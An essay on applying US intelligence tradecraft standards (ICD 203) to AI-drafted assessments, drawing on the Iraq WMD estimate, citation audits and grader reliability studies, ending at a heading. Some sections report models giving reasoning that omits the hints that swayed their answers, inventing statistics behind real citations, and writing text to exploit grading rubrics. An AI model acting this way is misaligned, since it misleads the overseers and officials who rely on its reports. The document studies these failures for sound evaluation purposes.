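"The rebels are likely to close the road this week (about 70%). This estimate rests on one report, from a driver whose access nobody has confirmed. One ordinary contradicting report would lower it to about 43%. A drone flight is due tomorrow."

For the second:

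"The rebels are likely to close the road this week (about 70%). This estimate is based on five reports from drivers in different villages, with no known link between them. One ordinary contrary report would lower it to about 63%. No more reports are due this week."

An agency that must state a level could add "low" or "high" in a separate sentence, but the official could act on these labels without it. The origins should come from the agency's source records, and the 43% and 63% from running the model again with an invented contrary report added, so that most of the content does not come from the model's own impressions.

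A rerun shows how far the model's estimate would move, which may differ from how far it should. The agency could check the model's weighting on problems with known answers, like those of Shao and colleagues. It could also save each label and compare the predicted movement with how far the estimate moves when a real report arrives. That would test the prediction directly, often before anyone knows whether the rebels closed the road.

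## Telling information, assumptions and judgments apart

A label such as "one report, from a driver whose access nobody has confirmed" helps only if the reader can tell which sentences repeat the driver's report and which the model added. The third tradecraft standard in ICD 203 covers this distinction. Under it, analysts should state their key assumptions and what follows if those are wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which ODNI describes as things that would alter the judgment if detected.

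In the ceasefire example, the assumption was that local commanders obey the capital. An artillery battery opening fire without orders would be an indicator that this assumption is wrong. An official who knows both can tell from the news that the argument is failing, without waiting for the next assessment.

### The tanker trucks in the Iraq estimate

One heading in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq began "We Assess That Baghdad Has Begun Renewed Production" and listed four chemical agents. Unlike "Baghdad Has Chemical Weapons", this wording marked the claim as a judgment. It still misled readers because it didn't state the assumption behind that judgment.

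A presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reconstructed the reasoning in its *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005:

1. Satellite images showed "Samarra-type" tanker trucks at suspected weapons sites.
2. Iraq had regularly used these trucks in chemical weapons shipments in the late 1980s and the Gulf War, so their presence indicated chemical weapons activity.
3. The trucks were involved on such a scale that Iraq must already have sent chemical weapons to its forces.
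4. Iraq could have done that only if it had restarted production within the past year.

Only the first step is information. The second is an assumption, and the later steps depend on it. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the sites with the strongest indications and concluded that the activity was conventional maintenance and logistics. The commission pointed out that the trucks might have been there to supply water or put out fires. Some human sources had also reported renewed production, but the agencies considered none of those reports highly reliable.

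Suppose each of the three inferences had an 80% chance of being right if the one before it was right. The chance that all three were right would then be 0.8³, or about 51%. Each step would be "likely" on the US scale, but the conclusion would have only a "roughly even chance". The probability that Iraq had restarted production could have been higher, because it might have done so even if the trucks carried water, but in that case the images would not have been evidence for it.

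The Senate Intelligence Committee and the commission both called this problem "layering", which means building one assessment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. The estimate of the stockpile had the same fault. In 1999 the agencies had put it at 10 to 100 metric tons, mainly because Iraq had not accounted for all its old weapons. The top of that range became the bottom of the 2002 range, 100 to 500 tons. Layering also happened across subjects. A senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons team had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a programme. Reports of mobile biological weapons laboratories, made up by a source code-named Curveball, then pushed the team the other way.

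All of this rested on a broader assumption that Iraq was hiding its weapons. Both inquiries considered this suspicion reasonable, given Iraq's record. But analysts came to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment, so almost nothing could count against the assumption. The CIA's nuclear analysts told the commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable human source could have led them to conclude that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. If they had had to name indicators in the estimate, readers would have seen how strong the evidence had to be for them to reach that conclusion.

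The Senate committee concluded that the estimate "portrayed what intelligence analysts thought and assessed as what they knew". A passage that followed the later standard might have read:

"Images show tanker trucks at suspected weapons depots. Iraq used trucks of this type for chemical weapons in the 1980s, and we assume that these trucks serve the same purpose now. If they carry water or fight fires, the case for renewed production rests on weaker evidence, including reports from human sources that we do not consider highly reliable. Finding the same trucks at depots with no link to chemical weapons would weaken our judgment."

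This would have given a policymaker an obvious question to ask about the trucks, though it would probably not have changed the analysts' minds. The CIA was this candid in its paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaida, which told readers that it took an aggressive, "dot-connecting" approach. The weapons estimate also leaned towards the worst case because war was approaching, but its readers could not have known that.

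### What an AI tool would have to do

McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, sets out what the third standard would require of an AI tool. McMahon, a senior US government intelligence analyst who wrote the paper as a fellow at Harvard, also argues for amending ICD 203. The main requirements are:

- The tool cites its source documents, so that an analyst can check them and recreate the finding.
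- It shows exactly what it took from a document, for instance by quoting it.
- It keeps facts apart from characterisations, and gives the basis for any characterisation.
- Its assumptions stay consistent throughout a project but change when new information contradicts them.

McMahon uses a surveillance report as an example. A team following an espionage suspect writes that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. If the tool summarises this only as the suspect "drove evasively", it replaces three observations with a conclusion about motive. The suspect might have been lost or drunk. The tool should list what the team saw and then add, separately, that such driving may indicate counter-surveillance, citing a source that describes what counter-surveillance looks like. If a second report establishes that somebody else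 was driving, the tool has to revise everything it concluded about the suspect.

Even a close paraphrase can add information. In McMahon's own paper, the suspect first drives through "stop lights" and, a page later, through "red lights". The intended meaning is clear enough there, but the second wording adds that the lights were red, and driving through a green light isn't odd. A model that condenses hundreds of reports could make the same kind of small change where the difference matters.

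McMahon proposes testing these requirements with a simple AI tool and a sample set of documents, but does not run the test. To keep the test simple, McMahon leaves out the parts of the standard that cover what follows if an assumption is wrong and which indicators would alter the judgment. But those parts would have revealed the most about the reasoning on the trucks, so an agency that runs the test should restore them.

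### Do the cited sources support the sentences?

Researchers have tested the first two requirements on public "deep research" tools, which search the web and write long reports with citations. A citation can fail because the source does not exist or because it does not support the sentence. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, gives an example of both. One report correctly gave the price of a $35 billion takeover but cited a web page that had never existed. Another said the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but the government page it cited dates the closure to 3 November. Overall, 10–20% of claims could not be verified from their citations.

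*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine versions of public search and research tools on 303 questions and measured the share of relevant statements that none of the tool's listed sources supported. In the deep research modes, this share was 12.5% for GPT-5, 54% for Gemini, 75% for YouChat, 90% for Copilot and 97.5% for Perplexity. Where these tools attached a citation, the source supported the sentence 40–80% of the time.

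The highest figures need some caution. On average, a Perplexity report in the study contained about six citations, more than half of them accurate, but far less than one relevant statement that a source supported. Most of the accurate citations must therefore have been attached to statements that the study classed as irrelevant. A language model classified the statements, and its judgments of whether a source supported a statement correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 over 100 checks).

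Other audits found fewer errors. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports that the cited sources did not support one claim in nine. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool to 94% for Claude with web search. People make citation errors too. The human baseline in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) is a manual check that found errors in about 25% of citations and major errors in about 12%. The studies define errors differently, so their results can't establish whether the best tools cite more accurately than people. All of them found errors, though, so an agency can't treat a citation as proof that a sentence is information.

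### Lost citations and invented facts

An unsupported sentence may be invented, or it may be true but have lost its source before the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separated these cases for three leading open-source research systems, using 20 questions. Each system passes material through models that search, models that write notes and one that assembles the report. The researchers traced each faulty sentence to the step where the fault arose. The last column below is a rough calculation, the share of faulty sentences multiplied by the share of faults that were unsupported content.

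| System | Sentences that their citations support | Faults that were unsupported content | Sentences with unsupported content (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

MS-Agent did half as well as AI-Q on citations but seems to have invented slightly less. Some of its citations pointed to its internal notes instead of the original documents, so readers can't check them. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, repeatedly cited real sources for precise statistics it had made up. This is worse because the citation makes the invented figure look like information.

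Models made fewer mistakes when they summarised one document at a time. Faults appeared in 0.9% of sampled sentences in MS-Agent's single-document summaries and 15% in TrajectoryKit's, compared with 62% in AI-Q's, which covered all the documents from a search together. Sometimes one model invented a claim and later models repeated it unchanged, much as the Iraq estimate repeated the assumption about the trucks. Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple remedies on AI-Q. One gave the final model extracts from the original documents instead of notes, and the other told it not to use information without citations. On a larger set of 50 questions, where 64.5% of sentences were supported without either remedy, each raised that share by about 5 percentage points.

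These audits are a poor test of judgments. Hirsch and colleagues count a sentence as unsupported if the system's inputs do not fully support it, but inputs never fully support a real judgment. Some of the "inventions" may therefore be reasonable inferences that the tool wrote as facts, and they would be legitimate in an intelligence assessment if they were labelled as judgments.

No published study appears to have asked a model to mark every sentence of an assessment as information, assumption or judgment and then checked the marks. The closest evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues, who used a model as a judge to sort 50 sentences into six categories, such as "hallucination" and "no issues". The model matched the graduate students' final verdict on 76% of the sentences. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with them beyond chance was 0.62, compared with 0.71 between pairs of students.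 A second model could therefore probably catch many wrong marks, though it would miss some and flag some correct ones.

A sentence can be correctly marked as information because it matches its source, yet still repeat another model's guess if that source is AI-generated. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found that about 16% of the sources they cited on politics, health and the environment were AI-generated.

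### Document, training or inference

When an analyst leaves out a citation, a colleague can ask where the sentence came from. A model's sentence can come from a document it retrieved, from its training text, or from an inference, and the wording can be the same in all three cases. For example, "The rebels closed this road for nine days last spring" might come from a report in the file or a news article in the training text, or the model might have inferred it from a report that food ran short in the valley for nine days.

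Venkit and colleagues note that knowledge from training makes it hard to ensure that an answer relies only on the documents provided. Even when a statement has a citation, the model may have written it from memory. Checking whether a statement is true also doesn't show where the model got it. For example, *ReportBench* (2025), a test of AI-written literature surveys, checks statements without citations by combining several answers in a vote, which can establish only that a statement is probably true.

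A statement's origin matters even when the statement is true. ICD 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how current the information is and whether an adversary may have planted it. An analyst cannot do this for a fact with no identifiable source. The model may also count one source as two if the news article in the training text quoted the same driver as the report in the file.

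An agency can test whether a model is relying on the file or on its training by giving it a copy with one detail changed, such as a road closure of four days instead of nine. If the model still writes "nine", it is probably drawing on its training. For routine work, software could allow the mark "information" only when the model supplies a passage that appears word for word in the file. Someone, or another model, would still have to check that the passage supports the sentence. Useful background from training could have its own mark, such as "background, no source". ICD 203 has no such category, but using one would be more honest than calling the sentence information.

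### Do written reasons reflect what drove the answer?

Writers who say that their argument depends mainly on one assumption are making a claim about their own reasoning. "If the trucks carry water, our case is much weaker" is true only if the judgment depended on what the trucks were assumed to carry. Models can write such sentences fluently, but several experiments suggest that the reasons they give often leave out what influenced their answers.

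In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often, including when it was wrong. Their step-by-step explanations gave reasons for (A) based on the question and almost never mentioned the pattern in the examples.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer, and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer. This could mislead readers, because Steyvers and colleagues found that people trust longer explanations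 more.

These models are old, but Zhou and colleagues' 2026 removal tests gave similar results for most of the frontier models tested. All three experiments used artificial nudges, so they do not show how often a model's reasons are incomplete in ordinary work. When a model needs a written calculation to reach an answer, the calculation probably does influence the result.

A model's explanation can also be a good argument even if it did not produce the answer. An analyst can check its evidence and logic and adopt it if they hold up. But the analyst can't rely on the model's account of what would change its estimate. To find that out, the analyst has to change the assumption and run the model again.

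### A marked-up paragraph

Suppose a model has read a file of reports about the mountain road and writes a paragraph, marking each sentence as instructed. The first column below shows the paragraph, one sentence to a row.

| Sentence | Model's mark | What a reader with the file can verify |
|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday a driver saw rebels unloading concrete blocks at the pass (report 4). | information | Report 4 contains this, so the mark is right. The driver could still be mistaken. |
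| The rebels closed the same road for nine days last spring. | information | No report in the file contains this. A search might show that it is true, but not where the model got it. |
| They are now preparing a roadblock (report 4). | information | Report 4 mentions blocks but no roadblock. The mark is wrong, because this is a judgment. |
| The local commander can close the road without permission from the rebel leadership. | assumption | No report settles this, so the mark is right. The file cannot show whether the model's estimate depends on it. |
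| If the commander needs permission, a closure this week is much less likely. | judgment | The mark is right, but only another run of the model can show whether its estimate would fall. |
| The rebels will probably close the road this week. | judgment | No report states this, so the mark is right. By the end of the week, the reader will know whether it happened. |

An official who receives only the finished paragraph can verify almost none of this. The marks look careful, and the paragraph openly states one assumption and what follows if it is wrong. But the third sentence also depends on an unstated assumption, that the blocks are for a barrier and not for building work, just as the Iraq judgment depended on an assumption about the trucks.

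To find out which assumption matters more, the agency could run the model again with an invented report that the commander needs permission, and then with one that the blocks are for a school. Suppose the estimate falls from 70% to 68% in the first run and from 70% to 40% in the second. The fifth sentence is then a false account of the model's estimate, and the third should be replaced with:

"The driver did not say what the blocks were for. We assume the rebels will use them to close the road. If the blocks are for building work, the chance that the road will be closed falls to about 40%."

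Six sentences are relatively easy to check, but *DeepFact* (2026) found that a single deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that one difficult claim can take hours to resolve. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that tools link every key claim to specific evidence, which would make each check easier. Readers will still have to choose what to check first, and the assumption that most affects the estimate is a sensible place to start.

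The convoy shows what such a check can be worth. Suppose the model gives a 75% chance that the blocks are for a roadblock, and an 80% chance of closure if they are. Its overall estimate is consistent with those figures:

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%

At 70%, either route has an expected cost of $70,000. If someone can find out what the blocks are for before the convoy leaves, the official will pay $70,000 for the detour in the first case and accept an expected loss of $40,000 on the mountain road in the second. That lowers the overall expected cost to $62,500, so finding out is worth up to $7,500.

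## Whether analysts follow the standards and whether graders can tell

US intelligence agencies have graded their own assessments against ICD 203 since soon after its first version appeared in 2007. An official who receives an AI-generated draft would want a similar check, with someone other than the writer judging whether the draft explains its uncertainty and separates information from assumptions. But a good grade is useful only if graders agree with one another and judge more than the wording.

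### How agencies grade their products

The directive requires every agency to run its own review programme and report on it each year. ODNI runs another programme that covers all the agencies. Each year it chooses subjects or regions to review, and reports its findings to Congress.

Kevin Riehle, who spent his career in US intelligence, describes the grading procedure in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (2025). An ODNI group draws a random sample of products. Two graders separately score each product from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each tradecraft standard, then discuss their scores until they agree. A third grader reviews the result. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has pairs of its own analysts do this every six months. They come from a different division than the analysts who wrote the product, so they see it fresh but may know little about its subject.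 DIA reports the scores only in aggregate and uses them to find out which skills need more training.

ODNI's graders normally leave out the standard on accuracy because it is hard to establish whether a judgment was right. A product's grades therefore mostly reflect how its authors sourced, reasoned and worded it.

Graders work from a 26-page rating scale that ODNI has not published. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) reports that the scale defines each standard, sets out the criteria for each score and adds about a page of guidance. For accuracy, it replaces the scores with the labels "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which seem to describe how definite a judgment is, not whether it came true.

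### What the public knows about the results

Officials say the grades have improved. Thomas Fingar claimed that data on thousands of products showed this, and in 2010 Robert Cardillo, then at DIA, reported steady improvement there. Bishop (2024), in *Benchmarking Best Practices*, repeats the claim for the whole intelligence community but cites a 2011 article for it. He also cites ODNI's 2022 briefing to Congress on its reviews, but that briefing is on an internal network. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether grades have kept rising. Higher grades could mean that analysts reason better, or only that they have learned what graders look for.

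One ODNI report, from 2016, is now partly public. It covers the Office of Naval Intelligence, and its graders did assess accuracy. According to Riehle, they found that 87% of the intelligence community's forecasts "tested accurate", compared with about 56% of the naval office's. They also classed 45% of all judgments as "unclear", though Riehle does not say whether that figure covers only the naval products. ICD 203 requires judgments to be worded clearly enough to assess later, so a large share of these seem to have failed a basic requirement.

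The quality of the reviews also depends on who runs them. When Riehle took over counterintelligence analysis at the Defense Department in 2011, he found a grading process that "was not serious and provided little usable data". He rebuilt it, but it lapsed soon after he left. Analysts may also have little reason to care about their grades. Experts at a 2020 ODNI-sponsored conference complained that managers often reward analysts for the number of products they publish rather than the quality, according to CENTRA Technology's *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards* (2020).

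### Do graders agree with one another?

Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, ran what they believe was the first test of whether different people grade the same product alike. The graders were postgraduate students in London who had experience with marking schemes but not with intelligence work. They graded short reports on invented intelligence problems that came with all the information needed to solve them. They used a version of ODNI's scale that left out the standard on consistency with earlier analysis, because none existed.

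In the first experiment, students had about half an hour to read the scale before grading. In the second, new students also spent 45 minutes grading a practice report in groups of two or three and agreeing on its scores. The reliability figure in the table is close to 1 if scores differ only because of differences between the reports, and close to 0 if a report's score depends on who graded it. Marcoci and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as poor and 0.6 or more as good.

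| | Without practice | With practice |
|---|---|---|
| graders | 41 | 36 |
| reports | 27 | 13 |
| reliability of three graders' combined score | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| average gap between two graders, out of 24 points | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| correlation with expert ratings | 0.29 | 0.61 |

The improvement is encouraging but uncertain. Only ten reports in the second experiment had three graders, and the true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.89. The students who graded a report had also practised together, so they may have shared an interpretation of the scale that another group would not. The experts whose ratings served as the benchmark were not fully independent either, because they belonged to the research project that produced the reports.

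Practice helped graders agree more, mainly on the standards for uncertainty, alternatives, implications and visual material. They still disagreed substantially about sources, accuracy and logic, which arguably matter more.

In the same project, 15 graders in Melbourne then each graded 64 reports over four days, after two hours of training. Their grades made it possible to calculate how reliability depends on the number of graders.

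| Graders whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

Averaging helps because one grader's severity partly cancels another's leniency. If r is the reliability of a single grader, a standard formula predicts the reliability of k graders:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r at 0.37, the formula gives 0.64 for three graders, close to the measured 0.61. Three is therefore about the minimum for a dependable score. ODNI also uses three people, but two agree on a score through discussion and the third checks it. Real assessments are probably harder to grade than these puzzles, but ODNI's graders have more experience than the students. For these reasons, van Gelder, who worked on the project, expresses only "cautious optimism" about the official reviews.

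### Grading the form

Graders can agree with each other even when the scale measures the wrong thing. Several of the Melbourne graders complained that the scale encouraged box-ticking. One felt that it "rewarded just putting headings and separating information", even when the author had done this badly. Another pointed out that a probability with no explanation earned a "fair", while one with a wrong explanation could earn less. Analysts might therefore get better grades by explaining less.

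The rule on information, assumptions and judgments is especially easy to grade superficially. Van Gelder explains that to grade it well, a grader has to work out what the assumptions are, which can be as hard as writing the analysis. A tired grader may only check that the product contains some assumptions, and give more points for more of them.

Adding up the scores can also hide a serious flaw. A product that scores 0 for logic and 3 on the seven other numbered standards would get 21 points out of 24. Multiplying the scores would give that product 0, but it would also give 0 to an excellent product that had no charts. It is not publicly known whether ODNI calculates totals.

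### Do better grades mean more accurate judgments?

Marcoci and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the claim that ICD 203 improves analysis: people can apply the standards consistently, the standards capture good reasoning, and good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Their experiments offer some support for the first two but do not test the third. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers described the intelligence community's reliance on that third assumption as "a massive institutional bet".

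The bet is reasonable because an analyst who has to state an assumption and consider alternatives will sometimes notice a mistake before anyone else reads the draft. But there is little evidence on methods designed to make analysts do this. Marcoci and colleagues cite a review of 12 structured techniques for reducing bias. Researchers had studied only six, done credible research on three, and found consistent benefits from one. These techniques can also do harm, since a method that reduces overconfidence may produce underconfidence, and breaking a judgment into many small steps gives the analyst more chances to make a mistake.

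Some critics think the standards reward the wrong qualities. Josh Kerbel argues that complex problems call for creativity, which sometimes means breaking rules. Mark Lowenthal, the author of a widely used textbook on intelligence, accepts that the standards can help analysts avoid pitfalls but says following them won't necessarily make analysis accurate.

Others doubt that poor tradecraft caused the failures that led to ICD 203. Before the Iraq war, a US official who had met Curveball, the source who made up the mobile laboratories, warned the CIA about his credibility. The deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". No rule about wording would have changed that, but a clear warning in the estimate about the source could have informed Congress and other readers.

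Marcoci and colleagues conclude that ICD 203 has brought at least marginal improvements. This goes beyond their evidence, because they compared graders with one another rather than comparing analysis from before and after the directive. Riehle describes a 1990 estimate that correctly predicted the break-up of Yugoslavia, though officials largely ignored it. He thinks it would have scored well on most of the standards, but one case can't show that high grades and accuracy usually go together.

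ODNI could test the claim directly because it has graded thousands of products. It could take those with clear forecasts, find out what happened, and check whether the highly graded ones have better Brier scores. Australia's Office of National Intelligence already collects much of the information needed for such a test. It reviews whether its key judgments are still valid after a year and has the responsible branches note how they met the standards. According to CENTRA Technology, however, these long reviews keep analysts from writing new products.

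### What the wording is worth when a model writes it

Even if the grades have told readers something about human analysts, they may tell them much less about a model. Stating an assumption takes a person some thought, so a careless analyst is more likely to skip it. Suppose that half of all drafts rest on careful reasoning, and that 90% of the careful drafts and 30% of the careless ones state their main assumption. A reader who sees the assumption can then raise the chance that the draft is careful from 50% to 75%:

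0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

A model with ICD 203 in its instructions can easily include a stated assumption in every draft, whether or not the estimate depends on it. If every draft has one, both percentages become 100%, and the reader's estimated probability returns to 50%. The same applies to a sentence on confidence or a paragraph on alternatives.

The argument applies only to wording that a writer can produce without doing the work. If software can match a quotation to a report in the file, that is good evidence that the report contains those words, whoever added the quotation. A probability with a deadline is equally useful from a person or a model, because someone can check it later.

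There is little direct evidence on how well models follow the standards. The intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing has proposed research on how to verify that models comply with ICD 203, noting that models can invent sources and give different answers to the same question. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* describes the problem but offers no method or results. No published study appears to have had trained graders score a model's drafts on ODNI's scale.

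Studies of similar work suggest that good structure is easier for models than good analysis. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI and public-source intelligence, describes a test in which models could produce structured drafts, but none wrote reports that analysts would accept on complex questions, such as who was behind a cyberattack. The review also criticises researchers for treating a drafted report as verified intelligence.

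### Scoring everything

Easily produced, uniform wording also has an advantage, because software can score it in bulk. If every draft uses the same seven likelihood terms and gives each forecast a deadline, an agency can record all the forecasts and compare them with what happened. Readers can then see how often the events that a system labels "likely" happen, instead of having to infer care from the wording.

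Checking whether "likely" is being used correctly takes many forecasts. If 14 of 20 "likely" events happen, the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%, which is too wide a range to tell. If 68 of 100 happen, the range narrows to about 59–77%, which fits inside the US band of 55–80%. A model could write 100 forecasts in a day, but they would have to cover largely separate events, because forecasts about a single ceasefire, for example, could all fail together.

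Bulk scoring works less well for judgments whose outcomes will be known only years later, or never. An agency still has to grade the reasoning behind those, and it may want a model to do this too. Defense One reported that the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would check drafts as well as help write them. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, has a programme for checking analysts' own drafts. IARPA's *REASON* describes a tool that works like a grammar checker but comments on evidence and reasoning, for example by pointing out contrary evidence. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) set out plans for nearly four years of development and tests by an independent team.

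A model grader could read every product instead of a sample, but it has to do more than recognise approved phrases. In early tests described in RAND's *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, models sorted claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, designed to separate problems such as unsupported assertions, partial errors and inferences. They chose the right category 48–54% of the time, which is much better than guessing but not reliable enough for an agency to use in deciding which sentences are information.

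### Why averaging model graders may not help

The Melbourne project improved people's grades by averaging several graders. An agency could try the same with models, but automated graders can share errors, as forecasting models do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared five automated graders with human raters. In five cases where one grader was confidently wrong about how coherent a text was, all five graders gave the text the top mark, one level above the human rating, so averaging their scores would not have changed the result.

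The reliability formula would not reveal this problem, because it treats shared mistakes as agreement. Five models that all overrate fluent prose could have a reliability close to 1.

Disagreement between graders can also be useful. The London students' failure to agree on how to grade sources and logic suggested that the standards needed clearer definitions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that a model forced to give a verdict on an unclear case hides this kind of uncertainty. The agency would see a "2" for logic without knowing that experienced graders might have given anything from 1 to 3.

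It is riskier still to have a model revise its draft until another model gives it top marks. The final grade then mainly shows that the revisions raised the score, and they may have done so by improving the reasoning or only by adding phrases that score well. *PReMISE* (2026) offers a way to find out which. One model reads the grading criteria and tries to write text that exploits them, and another grades the result. A separate checker, who does not know the tactic or the score, then decides whether each high-scoring text is good or merely exploits the criteria. An agency could run this test on ODNI's scale before it lets a model grade real assessments.

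The agency should also give the grader drafts with known faults. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends a similar step for law exams, where an automated grader must first pass a test on answers whose correct result is known. For intelligence, the agency could prepare two copies of the paragraph about the mountain road. One would correctly label "They are now preparing a roadblock" as "judgment". The other would label it "information", although the cited report mentions only concrete blocks. A grader with access to that report should give the second copy a lower score for separating information from judgments. If it gives both copies the same score, it has missed the labelling error.

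Some of the material for such tests may already exist. Bishop describes editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who labelled each of their corrections with the tradecraft standard it served. They did this to measure how much editing improved the agency's products, but each correction also provides a faulty passage, a better version and the standard involved. An agency could give a model grader both versions without the label and check whether it prefers the corrected one for the reason the editor recorded.

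## Who answers for a judgment that an AI system drafted

If a judgment turns out to be wrong, the official who acted on it will want to ask someone why the agency believed it. ICD 203 assumes that such a person exists, as its references to the analyst's confidence and assumptions show. Its standard on objectivity also requires analysts to work with "awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning". An analyst who approves a model's draft can know the assumptions written in it, but did not do the reasoning behind it.

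### What "we assess" asserts

Intelligence agencies often introduce a judgment with the words "we assess". The phrase means that people examined the evidence and reached this conclusion. It also commits the agency to the conclusion, so officials and Congress can hold it responsible.

Suppose a model writes "We assess that the rebels will probably close the road" and an analyst approves the sentence. Approval commits the agency to the judgment, because an agency can take responsibility for anything it chooses to publish. But approval can't make it true that people examined the evidence, and nobody did if the analyst read only the draft. Similarly, a doctor who signs a trainee's letter becomes responsible for the treatment, but the words "I examined the patient" are still false if only the trainee did.

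One could fairly object that junior analysts draft, managers rewrite, and the "we" in a national estimate includes many people who never saw the raw reporting. If intelligence is already a form of delegation, as Martin describes it, using a model could be one more step in it.

The comparison with a junior analyst works for the commitment but less well for the examination. A manager can ask the analyst which report changed her mind, and she will usually remember something useful. Most of the frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested seldom credited the suggestions that had changed their answers. A careless analyst also risks her reputation, but when a model writes the draft, only the person who approves it has a reputation to lose, so much depends on how closely that person checks it.

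### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had produced it with AI. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out what their four anonymous sources described:

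1. A Special Operations Command analyst queried an AI chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
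5. Officials took a closer look at the intelligence, found the error and halted the operation.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The analyst worked for the command's Pacific branch, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Neither that branch nor the Pentagon commented to CNN.

*Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. None of these accounts says whether a second person reviewed the report before it circulated, what likelihood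 or confidence it stated, or whether it carried an AI label. *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes CNN's report that officials "dug deeper" and only then found that the analyst had used AI, so any AI label was probably easy to miss.

The accounts also don't establish how the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented the cargo, misread the manifest or combined genuine but unrelated records. Anyone who compared the report with the manifest would probably have caught an invention or a misreading. A false connection would have been harder to catch, because each record would have looked correct on its own.

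The analyst's second use of AI probably made the first more dangerous. Schuler observes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A chatbot had inferred what the cargo was. If the analyst had added a sentence disclosing this and the fact that nobody had checked the inference against the manifest, readers would have had a reason to check before the aircraft took off.

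A human check did eventually work, but the people who made it were about to board a foreign ship and had good reason to be careful. Most intelligence reports don't lead to an operation, so nobody may ever look closely enough to find any similar errors in them.

People disagree about who should have prevented the error. McMahon argues that analysts must remain accountable for their assessments, whatever tools they use. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led some of the Pentagon's early work on AI, said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He was speaking about a different failure, in which the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school.

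*Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports on a letter from three senior Democratic senators to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The senators asked them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. They accused the agencies of putting fast adoption ahead of governance, and wrote that strong tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No standard could ensure that, just as ICD 203 has not eliminated errors from human analysis.

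The analyst can answer for trusting the chatbot, while the command answers for circulating the report and the agency heads answer for handing out tools without saying how to check their output. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 called for putting AI models "directly in the hands" of three million military and civilian personnel, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying their output. It would be unfair to blame only the analyst for skipping a check that nobody had defined.

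### Rules for marking AI's part

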